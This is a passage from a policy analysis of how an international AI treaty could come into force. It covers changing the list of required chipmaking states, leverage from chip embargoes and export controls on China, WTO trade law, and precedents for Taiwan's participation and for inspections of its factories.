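A fixed list of states can become outdated before the treaty takes effect. The treaty's ordinary amendment rules can't be used during that time, because they have no legal force yet and the body that would apply them does not exist. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, the signatories and ratifying states can instead meet and adopt an additional agreement. Governments did this in 1994 to change the seabed mining rules in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, a few months before it took effect.

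The depositary can correct an error in a treaty's text if no signatory or ratifying state objects within a set time, according to ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*. The depositary could use this procedure to fix an incorrect total in an annex, but not to remove South Korea from the list of required states if its parliament voted against ratification, because the list would contain no error.

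The Trans-Pacific Partnership shows how governments can proceed without a required party that leaves. When the United States withdrew in 2017, the remaining eleven could no longer reach the 85 per cent economic share required for the treaty to take effect. They signed a new treaty in Santiago on 8 March 2018, which incorporates most of the old text by reference. Its entry-into-force clause, in Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, drops the economic share and requires ratification by six signatories or half of them, whichever is smaller. The new treaty took effect at the end of that year. The eleven could do this because they still gained from trading with one another. Members of an AI agreement could copy the procedure if Taiwan refused to join, but their agreement would not cover most AI processors.

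A rule can also replace a required state that withdraws, without a new treaty. The *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court*, as published on the European Patent Office (EPO) website, required thirteen ratifications, including those of the three member states where the most European patents had effect in 2012, the year before signature. The patent firm HGF listed those three as France, Germany and the United Kingdom in *The Unitary Patent gets more unified* (2015), with Italy as the fourth-largest market. The United Kingdom withdrew in 2020 after leaving the European Union, according to Chambers' *The Unified Patent Court 2025* (2025). The EPO now lists the three as Germany, France and Italy, and the agreement entered into force on 1 June 2023.

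Replacing a required state works for patents because the court can operate with Italy in Britain's place. A clause that required ratification by "the three largest producers of leading-edge logic" would likewise replace Taiwan with a state that might make 3 per cent of the world's supply. Any rule for replacing a chipmaking state should therefore also set a minimum share of world output for the relevant production step.

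Drafters can include a procedure for changing the requirements in the entry-into-force clause itself. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, provisions on how and when a treaty enters into force apply from the moment negotiators adopt the text. In 1997, willing governments met under the rubber agreement's own terms and brought it into force even though the threshold had not been met. An AI agreement could require the ratifying participants to meet if it were not in force after two years. They would recalculate the annex once and could remove a required party by a three-quarters vote.

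A vote to remove a state from the required list could harm states that had ratified only because they expected Taiwan or South Korea to be bound as well. They should be allowed to withdraw their ratification before the agreement takes effect without that supplier. The prospect of removal would also weaken the bargaining position of a state holding out for more money, but only if the others could manage without it. It might persuade Japan to ratify, if Japan were on the list because Micron makes memory there, but it would put little pressure on the Netherlands as long as nobody else could build an EUV machine.

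## Leverage over states that stay outside

Requiring a state to ratify before an AI agreement takes effect gives that state a veto. In return, the other members gain leverage over countries that refuse to join, because a coalition that includes the chipmaking states can stop selling those countries chips. *Leverage* is the cost the suppliers can impose on a non-party minus the cost the non-party can impose on them. If an embargo would cost a country $50 billion a year and its retaliation would cost the suppliers $20 billion, the suppliers' leverage is $30 billion. The greater the leverage, the more likely the non-party is to give way first. An embargo can help even if neither side gives way, since a country without chips can't train a large model.

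The coalition's total losses can be a misleading measure, because a non-party can choose which member to retaliate against. If all $20 billion fell on the Netherlands, the Dutch government might resume sales even though the coalition as a whole was in the stronger position. To prevent this, members would have to share such losses.

Leverage also depends heavily on whether China joins. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China. If both joined, all the possible outsiders together would have about 18 per cent. The outsiders couldn't produce advanced chips without the chipmaking states' help, and they couldn't turn to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, instead of NVIDIA. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that most countries with many chips depend on trade with the United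 States, China or both.

If China stayed outside the agreement, the coalition would face a country with its own chip industry, a huge home market and near-monopolies on several minerals. China might also supply chips to other states outside the agreement, though its factories can't yet meet demand at home.

### What non-parties would lose

Article VI of MIRI's draft denies AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties by default. It also restricts equipment sales between members more than chip sales. Chip sales have a presumption of approval, but before approving an equipment sale, the Executive Council must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips usually last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more. They worry most about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with other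 members' machines and then withdraws.

The article also covers advanced chips that are not for AI. Parties could trade these freely among themselves but would need authorisation to sell them to non-parties. If officials used that power strictly, a non-party could have trouble buying processors for phones and ordinary servers. That would harm it far more than losing AI chips alone, but suppliers would also lose more sales.

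States outside the agreement could still rent AI chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as a possible further step. A ban would make staying outside harder, but it would also give those states a stronger reason to build their own chips, which inspectors would not see.

Other proposals, including the Secure Chips Agreement, rely on similar trade terms. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have members restrict non-members' access to high-end hardware and give technical help to countries that join.

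### Trade bans in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. Article 4, as strengthened in 1990, banned parties from importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from non-parties starting in 1990 and from exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. It also provided for a ban on importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could escape these bans if the parties found that it was complying with the protocol's limits.

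Every UN member state has since joined the Montreal Protocol, but the trade bans were only one reason. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in February 1992, before the bans on CFC exports and on products containing CFCs took effect, which suggests that the bans influenced its decision. China and India had held out for money, and joined in 1991 and 1992 after governments set up a fund to help developing countries replace CFCs. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if those two countries joined. Joining also became cheaper as chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs. A country that gave up frontier AI would have no comparable substitute.

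The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their embargo, has a more mixed record. Since April 2000, the convention's members have been allowed to trade one group of weapons precursors only with each other. They may still sell a second group, which industry uses in large quantities, to non-members that certify the end use. The prospect of the ban probably helped persuade the United States to ratify. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports.

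The ban has not brought in the remaining states. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. So trade limits seem to work on countries that have exports to lose and no strong objection to the treaty, but not on those that stay out for security reasons. Governments that see advanced AI as vital to their defence would probably behave more like Egypt than like South Korea in 1992.

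### How quickly an outsider would fall behind

Suppose a non-party has 15 per cent of the world's AI compute and can neither buy nor make more. If the world total doubles three times, the non-party's share falls to about 2 per cent. At the current growth rate, this would take a little over two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is nearly the same pace.

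An agreement like MIRI's would stop most of that growth. The draft lets the Executive Council cap chip production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows a modest expansion. If members just replaced worn-out chips, the non-party's share would fall only as its own chips failed.

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports that some critics of the industry's accounting put the chips' realistic life at two or three years, while NVIDIA defends a figure of four to six. It also cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. Goedecke, a blogger, notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old AI chips at full use. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020.

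These figures conflict partly because they measure different things. As Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains, each generation of chips does more work per watt, so an old chip can stop being worth its electricity while it still functions. A country under embargo couldn't get newer chips, so it would keep running its old ones. Those might even get faster, since better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first, according to Fortune (2025). The physical failure rate is therefore a better guide to how long the country's chips would last than the shorter estimates are.

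The table shows how the non-party's share would change. In the two columns for a freeze, members keep their own stock constant.

| Time since embargo | World total doubles every nine months | Freeze, 9% of outsider's chips fail each year | Freeze, a third fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 9 months | 7.5% | 14% | 12% |
| 18 months | 3.8% | 13% | 9% |
| 27 months | 1.9% | 12% | 7% |
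| 5 years | 0.1% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 years | Close to zero | 6% | 0.3% |

If 9 per cent of its chips failed each year, an outsider's share of chips would take about 23 years to fall to 2 per cent. An embargo makes an outsider fall behind quickly only if members race ahead, and the agreement exists to prevent that race.

Even a small share of the world's AI chips can be dangerous. A recent estimate puts the world total at the equivalent of 20 million H100s, and 15 per cent of that is 3 million. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach its ceiling for a training run, so 3 million could in principle reach it in about six minutes, and 300,000 in under an hour. The ceiling is deliberately low, and passing it would not by itself produce a superintelligence. But a country that already has millions of chips could pass it long before they wore out, so the agreement needs such countries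 as members. An embargo is better suited to keeping countries with few chips from acquiring more.

### What export controls have done to China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and allied suppliers have added their own limits. These controls are the closest thing to a test of a chip embargo, although they have had many gaps.

China has a small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, and that their share had been falling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch's figure leaves out, and puts China's access at about an eighth. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes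 that China's share, measured by the power its chips draw, will rise from 11 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2031. The 15 per cent in the example is therefore high for China today but not for the near future.

According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

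Export controls appear to be limiting China's production of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's output, which is equivalent to 23 million. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use a slower type of memory, and only about 240,000 will use HBM made in China. The rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that reached it in breach of the controls. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028. For the next few years, South Korea's refusal to sell memory may therefore limit China's AI chip production more than the Dutch refusal to sell new lithography machines does.

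China trails the United States by much less in the quality of its AI models than in hardware. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in May 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, while the United States kept its lead in compute. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. This finding covers one company and one skill, but it suggests that a country with perhaps an eighth of the world's compute can stay within a year of the leaders. Rented chips helped, as did distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

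A further American rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, is closing one of those routes by barring data centres outside the United States from providing significant computing power to Chinese clients without a licence. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, cite an estimate that such data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected this rented capacity to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, over three times Huawei's output for 2026. Tencent has warned that its next generation of models may take longer to develop, and Alibaba that it may cut back its data centre plans. Chinese suppliers can't easily fill the gap. SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and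 buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

Analysts agree that the rule hurts China in the short term but disagree about its later effects. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) argues that Huawei can't catch NVIDIA and that the controls should stay. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to give Beijing a stronger incentive to develop its own advanced chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who also expect a faster shift to domestic chips and say computing power is only partly constrained.

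Both sides may be right, over different periods. The memory figures suggest that the controls will hold back Chinese output until at least 2028. But the controls also make Chinese buyers more willing to accept inferior domestic chips, and those sales fund the industry that would eventually weaken the controls.

Four years of controls have not led China to accept any limit on its AI development, but Washington never offered to lift them in exchange for one. The experience is therefore poor evidence of whether an embargo can persuade a government to sign a treaty, though it is good evidence of the damage an embargo can do. Beijing has also kept out foreign chips to protect its own industry, which suggests it may not sign a treaty to get more of them. Kok and colleagues report that it withheld approval for about 600,000 of NVIDIA's H200 processors to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 has about the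 same raw processing power as an H100, so the shipment had about two thirds of the processing power of Huawei's output for the year.

### Retaliation against suppliers

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. On 9 October 2025 it announced licensing rules that covered even some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the new rules for a year. By threatening to restrict supply, it had won a concession from the United States, the most powerful of the chipmaking states, which suspended a recent rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

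Cheap chips can also give a state leverage, as when China used them to put pressure on the Netherlands, the home of ASML. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple car chips costing a few cents each. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan. Carmakers ran short of chips, Honda cut production in North America, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

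Retaliation has not always worked. When South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, Chinese authorities closed dozens of shops belonging to Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the land, and Chinese tour groups stopped visiting South Korea. South Korea kept the system, although it later said it had no plans to add more. Whether retaliation works may depend on how quickly the target can find other customers or suppliers.

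Threatening to cut off access to the Chinese market now works less well against some companies, because they have already lost most of their sales there. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has told investors it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market, and that the bank Bernstein expects NVIDIA's share of Chinese AI chip sales to fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent. ASML is more exposed because it still sells many of its machines in China.

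Market access also gives the coalition leverage. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China can profit from AI beyond the models themselves only if it can sell abroad, and that only a coalition can match China's scale. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-parties, much as the Montreal Protocol banned refrigerator imports. The largest importers would have to join the ban along with the chipmaking states.

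A general break in chip trade would hurt China more than the United States, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply. This supports the view that a coalition would have net leverage over China. But a Dutch minister whose country's car industry was about to stop production would still be under pressure to resume trade, and one minister's decision could be enough to break the embargo.

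If China joined the agreement, most of these threats would disappear. A smaller state that stayed out could still cause trouble if it controlled an important input, as Qatar does with helium, but chipmakers coped when war stopped Qatar's supply.

### Trade law

A non-party could also challenge an embargo at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibits most bans on exports to other members. Article XXI exempts measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, such as "war or other emergency in international relations".

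In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels may review whether a state invoking the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT faces an emergency, and found that one existed. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that an emergency justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on it. The security argument for restricting trade with non-parties would be more credible if many governments had joined the treaty because they considered superintelligence a threat to human survival. It would be more credible still if the treaty, like the Montreal Protocol, exempted non-parties that complied with its limits. A United Nations Security Council resolution could provide a firmer legal basis under another part of Article XXI. China can veto such a resolution, so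 this route is realistic only with its agreement.

Losing a case would not necessarily end the embargo. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government can block a ruling by appealing. But China, Japan and the European Union, whose commitment covers the Netherlands, have agreed to use a substitute appeals process among themselves. A final ruling against Japan or the European Union could let China impose trade penalties lawfully. The United States and South Korea have not joined the substitute process.

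### How much leverage needs ratification

Export controls by the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan already provide most of the possible leverage over China without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart accept that strong American export controls, together with very good protection against the theft of AI models, might make international cooperation unnecessary, at least in the short term.

Ratification could reduce smuggling under this embargo. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Inspectors could prevent much of this by tracking every processor from the factory, which would require the consent of the states where the factories are. Unlike today's controls, a treaty would also give China a stated set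 of conditions for ending the embargo.

The treaty would change more for countries that can now buy AI chips with few restrictions. If China joined and a Gulf state did not, for example, the Gulf state would lose its current access and could do little to retaliate. Ratification by the suppliers would add the most leverage over such countries, although Washington and Beijing could put a good deal of pressure on them on their own.

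A coalition could have this leverage without all five chipmaking states. Taiwan alone could cut an outsider off from most advanced processors, and South Korea from most of the memory used with them. Binding both would let the coalition still block one of these supplies if either state gave in to retaliation. Japan and the Netherlands would mainly help keep the outsider from building its own chip factories. Building them takes years, so the two states could ratify later without much loss of leverage.

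## Taiwan's capacity to join a treaty

Taiwan has made binding agreements for decades while its statehood remained in dispute, and several depositaries have accepted its treaty documents. Many people still doubt that it could ratify an AI agreement, because only about a dozen states recognise it and it has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971. That doubt combines four questions: whether Taiwan is a state, whether it can make binding agreements, whether a depositary would accept its document of ratification, and whether China would join a treaty that included it. Taiwan's record helps answer the second and third questions, but China's reaction is much harder to predict.

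### What Resolution 2758 settles

Taiwan's official name is the Republic of China (ROC). Its government ruled mainland China until it lost a civil war to the Communists, who founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) in 1949. The ROC government retreated to Taiwan, which the PRC has never governed, and kept China's seat at the United Nations until 25 October 1971, when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758. The resolution recognises the PRC's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expels those of Chiang Kai-shek, the ROC's leader. It does not mention Taiwan, and it leaves open who has sovereignty over the island and whether its government can make agreements.

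Beijing disagrees. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that the resolution settled who represents the whole of China, Taiwan included, and that Taiwan is "not a sovereign state". The paper also notes that once Resolution 2758 had passed, the Assembly never voted on a US-backed draft that would have seated both governments. That history shows that the Assembly would not seat two Chinese governments, but not that it decided whose territory Taiwan is, because a government can lose the right to speak for China and still govern an island. A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, accuses Beijing of deliberately distorting the resolution.

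The narrower reading fits the text better, but the United Nations Secretariat's reading is closer to Beijing's. The ministry quotes legal opinions in which the Secretariat's lawyers describe Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status".

Taipei maintains that the ROC is a sovereign state, that it is not subordinate to the PRC, and that only its elected government can represent its people. The United States recognises the PRC as China's sole legal government but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* records that the United States also assured Taipei in 1982 that it would not become involved in determining Taiwan's sovereignty. Negotiators therefore couldn't expect the United States to call Taiwan a state in an AI agreement, even if China did not join.

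Lawyers also disagree about whether Taiwan is a state. The usual test, from the 1933 Montevideo Convention, requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Some lawyers think Taiwan meets this test and is a state whether or not other states recognize it. James Crawford, whose book on the creation of states is a standard work, concluded that Taiwan was not a state because it had never clearly claimed to be separate from China. Others consider the island's status undetermined, because Japan gave it up in the 1951 peace treaty without naming a new owner.

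### Binding agreements and willing depositaries

Negotiators don't have to resolve that dispute. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only agreements between states, but its Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements with "other subjects of international law". The European Union, which is not a state, regularly makes treaties. An agreement can bind Taiwan if its government consents and the other participants accept that it has the power to do so.

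Taiwan's ability to join an AI agreement may depend on the choice of depositary. In 2007 Taiwan tried to ratify the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, but the Secretary-General's office returned its ratification document, citing General Assembly Resolution 2758. The office would probably do the same if the Secretary-General were the depositary for an AI agreement.

Other depositaries have been more willing to deal with Taiwan. South Korea, itself a chipmaking state, is the depositary for a convention on fishing in the North Pacific, and Taiwan's representative in Seoul signed the instrument to join that convention at the South Korean foreign ministry (Taipei Times, 2013). A treaty can also have several depositaries. The NPT had three, so a government that one of them did not recognise could go to another, and the ROC delivered its ratification in Washington in 1970.

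### Membership of the World Trade Organization

Taiwan is a full member of the WTO. Article XII of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* allows any "State or separate customs territory" to join if it has full autonomy over its external trade. The idea comes from the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The WTO's *Article XXXIII Accession* explains that GATT's drafters wrote "governments" instead of "states" so that governments without complete sovereignty could take part.

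Taiwan applied to join the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, in January 1990 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", naming the islands it controls. China set terms for the application but did not block it. In 1992 the chairman of the GATT's council announced that all members had acknowledged the view that there was only one China, and that the council would adopt China's terms of entry before Taiwan's. Ministers approved the two memberships a day apart in November 2001. On 2 December Taiwan deposited an "instrument of ratification", the phrase used in the Director-General's notice in the WTO's *Protocol of Accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen* (2001). It became a member on 1 January 2002.

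An AI agreement could not wait that long, though much of the delay came from China's own slow negotiations. The order of entry would be easy to copy, since Beijing and Taipei could deposit their documents on the same day, Beijing first.

Taiwan's acceptance can also help bring a treaty into force. The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies needed acceptance by two thirds of the members. Taiwan, which uses the name "Chinese Taipei" in several international bodies, accepted it on 18 February 2025 (Bahamas Trade Info, *Chinese Taipei formally accepts Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, bringing tally to 90*, 2025), when 21 more acceptances were still needed (World Fishing & Aquaculture, *Chinese Taipei accepts subsidies agreement*). When the agreement took effect that September, China's Ministry of Commerce called it a "pivotal milestone" in China's role in world fisheries governance. Beijing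 evidently did not mind that the count included Taiwan. However, Taiwan had already been a WTO member for 23 years, and any other member's acceptance would have served as well. An AI agreement that required chipmaking states to ratify could not take effect without Taiwan's acceptance.

Taiwan has equal standing in the WTO, with one vote like any other member and the right to bring complaints. In April 2026, the WTO certified a revised list of Taiwan's trade commitments and provided for its registration under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which covers treaty registration (WTO, 2026). The WTO has no inspectors who could serve as a model for inspecting chip factories.

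### Fishing entities in the Pacific

Taiwan has one of the world's largest fishing fleets, so the governments that set up a tuna commission for the western and central Pacific in 2000 needed its cooperation. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the fleet's size and reach gave Taiwan the leverage to expand its role in fisheries agreements. Taiwan's chip industry should give it considerably more leverage in negotiations over an AI agreement.

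The *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, which founded the tuna commission (WCPFC), treats Taiwan as a "fishing entity". Under Annex I, a fishing entity delivers a written instrument to New Zealand, the depositary, and must comply with the convention starting thirty days later. It takes part in the commission's decisions, and either side can take a dispute to binding arbitration. Members must also require their vessels to accept independent observers when fishing on the high seas or in other countries' waters. This gives outsiders access to Taiwanese property, although a chip factory has more secrets to protect than a fishing boat does.

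Taiwan is not quite an equal member. The convention reserves some roles for "Contracting Parties", which excludes fishing entities such as Taiwan. Only Contracting Parties can provide the chair, choose the headquarters and appoint the executive director, and only their ratifications bring amendments into force. Most importantly for an AI agreement, a fishing entity can join only after the convention has entered into force. If drafters copied Annex I word for word, Taiwan's consent could not count towards bringing an AI agreement into force.

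On the day governments signed the convention, Taiwan's delegate and the conference chairman signed the WCPFC's one-page *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000), in which Taiwan declared its intent to accept the convention's rules once it had met its domestic legal requirements. China had helped negotiate the convention and later joined it.

The same convention offers a useful way to limit vetoes, which is to let them expire. It required ratification by three states north of 20 degrees north, a group that includes the United States and the big fishing nations of East Asia, and by seven states south of that line. The northern states could therefore block the convention, but if three of them had not ratified within three years, any thirteen ratifications would be enough. The convention took effect through this fallback in June 2004.

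### Nuclear safeguards

The closest precedent for inspecting chip factories comes from nuclear power. On 6 December 1971, six weeks after Resolution 2758, the ROC signed a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreement, published by the IAEA as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), commits the ROC not to use listed nuclear material and equipment for any military purpose. It gives the IAEA the right to inspect them and requires the ROC to grant inspectors legal immunities. An arbitral tribunal can settle disputes, and its decisions bind all three parties.

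The United States already had inspection rights in Taiwan under an earlier bilateral agreement, and it agreed to suspend them only for as long as the agency could do the inspections. If the agency's board finds that the agency can't, the affected items come off its list and the American rights resume. A chip agreement could also name a backup inspector, but China is unlikely to want the United States in that role, because secret American chip purchases are the ones it would fear most.

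The IAEA's board gave China's place to Beijing that same month, but its inspections in Taiwan have continued. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the agency's stricter inspection measures through an exchange of letters, according to *IAEA* (2025), by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan* logs 108 person-days of work between July 2024 and June 2025, including unannounced inspections. In a 2025 safeguards report, the IAEA handles the island's status with a footnote, "And Taiwan, China", and a disclaimer that its choice of names implies no opinion.

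Taiwan has no vote in the agency, whose statute calls its members "states" (Defense One, 2020). It also has no seat on the board that would judge whether it had broken the rules.

The inspections did not always work. FDD (2021), a report from a Washington think tank, lists Taiwan among the places that pursued covert nuclear weapons work despite safeguards. American pressure ended that programme in 1988. TSMC's factories run day and night, so tracking their output would take far more than 108 person-days a year. The agreement shows that international inspectors can legally work in Taiwan, but not that a small team would detect determined efforts to cheat.

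### Unofficial offices and domestic law

The United States broke off official relations with Taiwan in 1979. The two governments have since dealt with each other through the American Institute in Taiwan, a private corporation funded by the U.S. government, and its Taiwanese counterpart, now called the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. The two offices sign agreements that both governments treat as binding. A 2013 agreement covers civil nuclear cooperation and is now the basis for the three-way safeguards. A 2023 agreement, which Congress approved by statute, covers customs procedures and other trade rules.

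An agreement of this kind could admit inspectors to TSMC's factories within months, and China could protest but not prevent it. The agreement would also give China no rights, and Chinese leaders would not trust an assurance from Washington alone.

Taiwan can also adopt a treaty's rules in its own law without joining. In 2009 it made two United Nations human rights covenants part of its domestic law, and it invites foreign experts to Taipei to review its record because the United Nations won't. It also phased out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol's rules, although it could not join the protocol. An export law for AI chips might be the fastest option, but Taiwan's legislature could repeal it.

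The table applies these precedents to a chip agreement.

| Precedent | Binds Taiwan? | Admits inspectors to a factory? | Gives Taiwan a vote? | Counts towards entry into force? | Survives Chinese objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO membership | Yes | No, drafters would have to add this | Yes | Yes | Yes, but China influenced the timing |
| Fishing entity | Yes | Partly: observers board ships | Yes, with fewer rights than states | No | Yes |
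| Three-way nuclear safeguards | Yes | Yes | No | Not applicable: took effect when all three signed | Yes, since 1971 |
| Agreements between unofficial offices | Yes, towards the United States | Yes, if both sides agree | No joint body, but Taiwan can refuse terms | Only if the main treaty provides for it | Yes, but gives China no assurance |
| Domestic law | Until Taiwan repeals it | By invitation | No | Only if the main treaty provides for it | Yes |

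No single precedent provides everything a chip agreement would need. The agreement would have to combine the WTO's rules on voting and counting with the inspection rights in the nuclear agreement.

### When China and Taiwan are both indispensable

The difficulty is greatest if an agreement needs both China, as an AI developer, and Taiwan, as a chipmaker. Wording that makes Taiwan more likely to join can make China less likely to join, whereas other required parties tend to encourage one another to ratify.

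To take an invented example, a treaty that named Taiwan as an equal party might have a 95 per cent chance of being ratified by Taiwan but only a 5 per cent chance of being ratified by China, so the chance of getting both would be about 5 per cent. If China instead ratified on behalf of "the whole of China, including Taiwan", Beijing would be content but Taipei would refuse, and Beijing's consent would be useless because it can't open factories it doesn't control. Wording that neither side liked, but that gave China a 50 per cent chance of joining and Taiwan a 70 per cent chance, would raise the chance of getting both to 35 per cent. The wording that gives either side the most dignity could therefore make the agreement least likely to take effect.

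One solution is to require monitoring of Taiwan's factories instead of ratification by Taiwan. The clause might read: "This Agreement enters into force 30 days after the states in Annex 1 have ratified it and the Preparatory Commission has certified that monitoring is in operation at factories that made at least half of the world's leading-edge logic in 2025." Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of that logic, so nobody could meet the condition without monitoring factories there. The text wouldn't mention Taiwan, and no depositary would have to decide whether a document from Taipei counted as a ratification.

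The agreement would then come into force in stages:

1. The signatory states set up a preparatory commission, as they did for the nuclear test ban.
2. The commission signs a permanent monitoring arrangement with whichever authorities control the factories, and a neutral government keeps the original.
3. Taiwan passes a law that gives inspectors access and requires export licences for AI chips.
4. Inspectors start counting chips, and the commission certifies that the monitoring works.
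5. The United States and China deposit their ratifications on the same day.

Taiwan would keep a veto in practice, because it could refuse to admit the inspectors. China would have to tolerate the commission's arrangement with Taiwan.

There is some reason to think China would accept inspections at TSMC. Nuclear safeguards in Taiwan serve China's interests, since Beijing does not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons. Inspections at TSMC would also serve its interests, since they could show that American companies were keeping to the agreement.

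Recent experience with other organisations is less encouraging. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but lost its invitation after it elected a president who would not endorse Beijing's one-China formula. The invitation had to be renewed each year, which gave Beijing repeated chances to block it, so a chip arrangement should have no renewal date. Wording that allows Taiwan to apply does not ensure its admission either. The Pacific trade pact that replaced the Trans-Pacific Partnership is open to any "State or separate customs territory", but Taiwan applied in September 2021, a few days after China, and the members left both applications waiting for years.

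If China still refused, the other governments would have to decide whose participation mattered more. They could get Taiwan's cooperation through Washington without a treaty, but they could not get China's that way. A main treaty that included China, with Taiwan's duties in separate agreements, would therefore be better than one that included Taiwan and lost China. That holds only if China accepted the inspectors' reports from Taiwan, because without them neither the United States nor China could verify the supply of new chips.

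### Four ways to write Taiwan in

Drafters could avoid the word "state" and open the treaty to "economies". The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum uses this term for its members, and China, Taiwan and Hong Kong all joined it in 1991. But the forum's commitments are voluntary, so nobody has had to establish an economy's rights and obligations. An AI agreement would need a definition modelled on the WTO's, such as "any government with full autonomy over semiconductor exports and over access to factories in its territory". This is the fairest option because Taiwan would be an ordinary participant, but for the same reason it is probably the hardest for Beijing to accept.

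A separate protocol would keep Taiwan out of the main text. States would sign the treaty, and "fabrication entities" would sign the protocol, which would impose equivalent duties on chips. Unlike the tuna convention, the protocol should let an entity join before the main treaty takes effect and should count its consent toward entry into force. Under Article XIII of the WTO's founding agreement, the agreement does not apply between two members if either refuses to have it apply when one of them joins. A similar provision could let Beijing and Taipei avoid any treaty relationship with each other. Taiwan would have to owe its duties to the inspection agency, because if it owed them only to individual members, China would have no remedy for a violation by TSMC.

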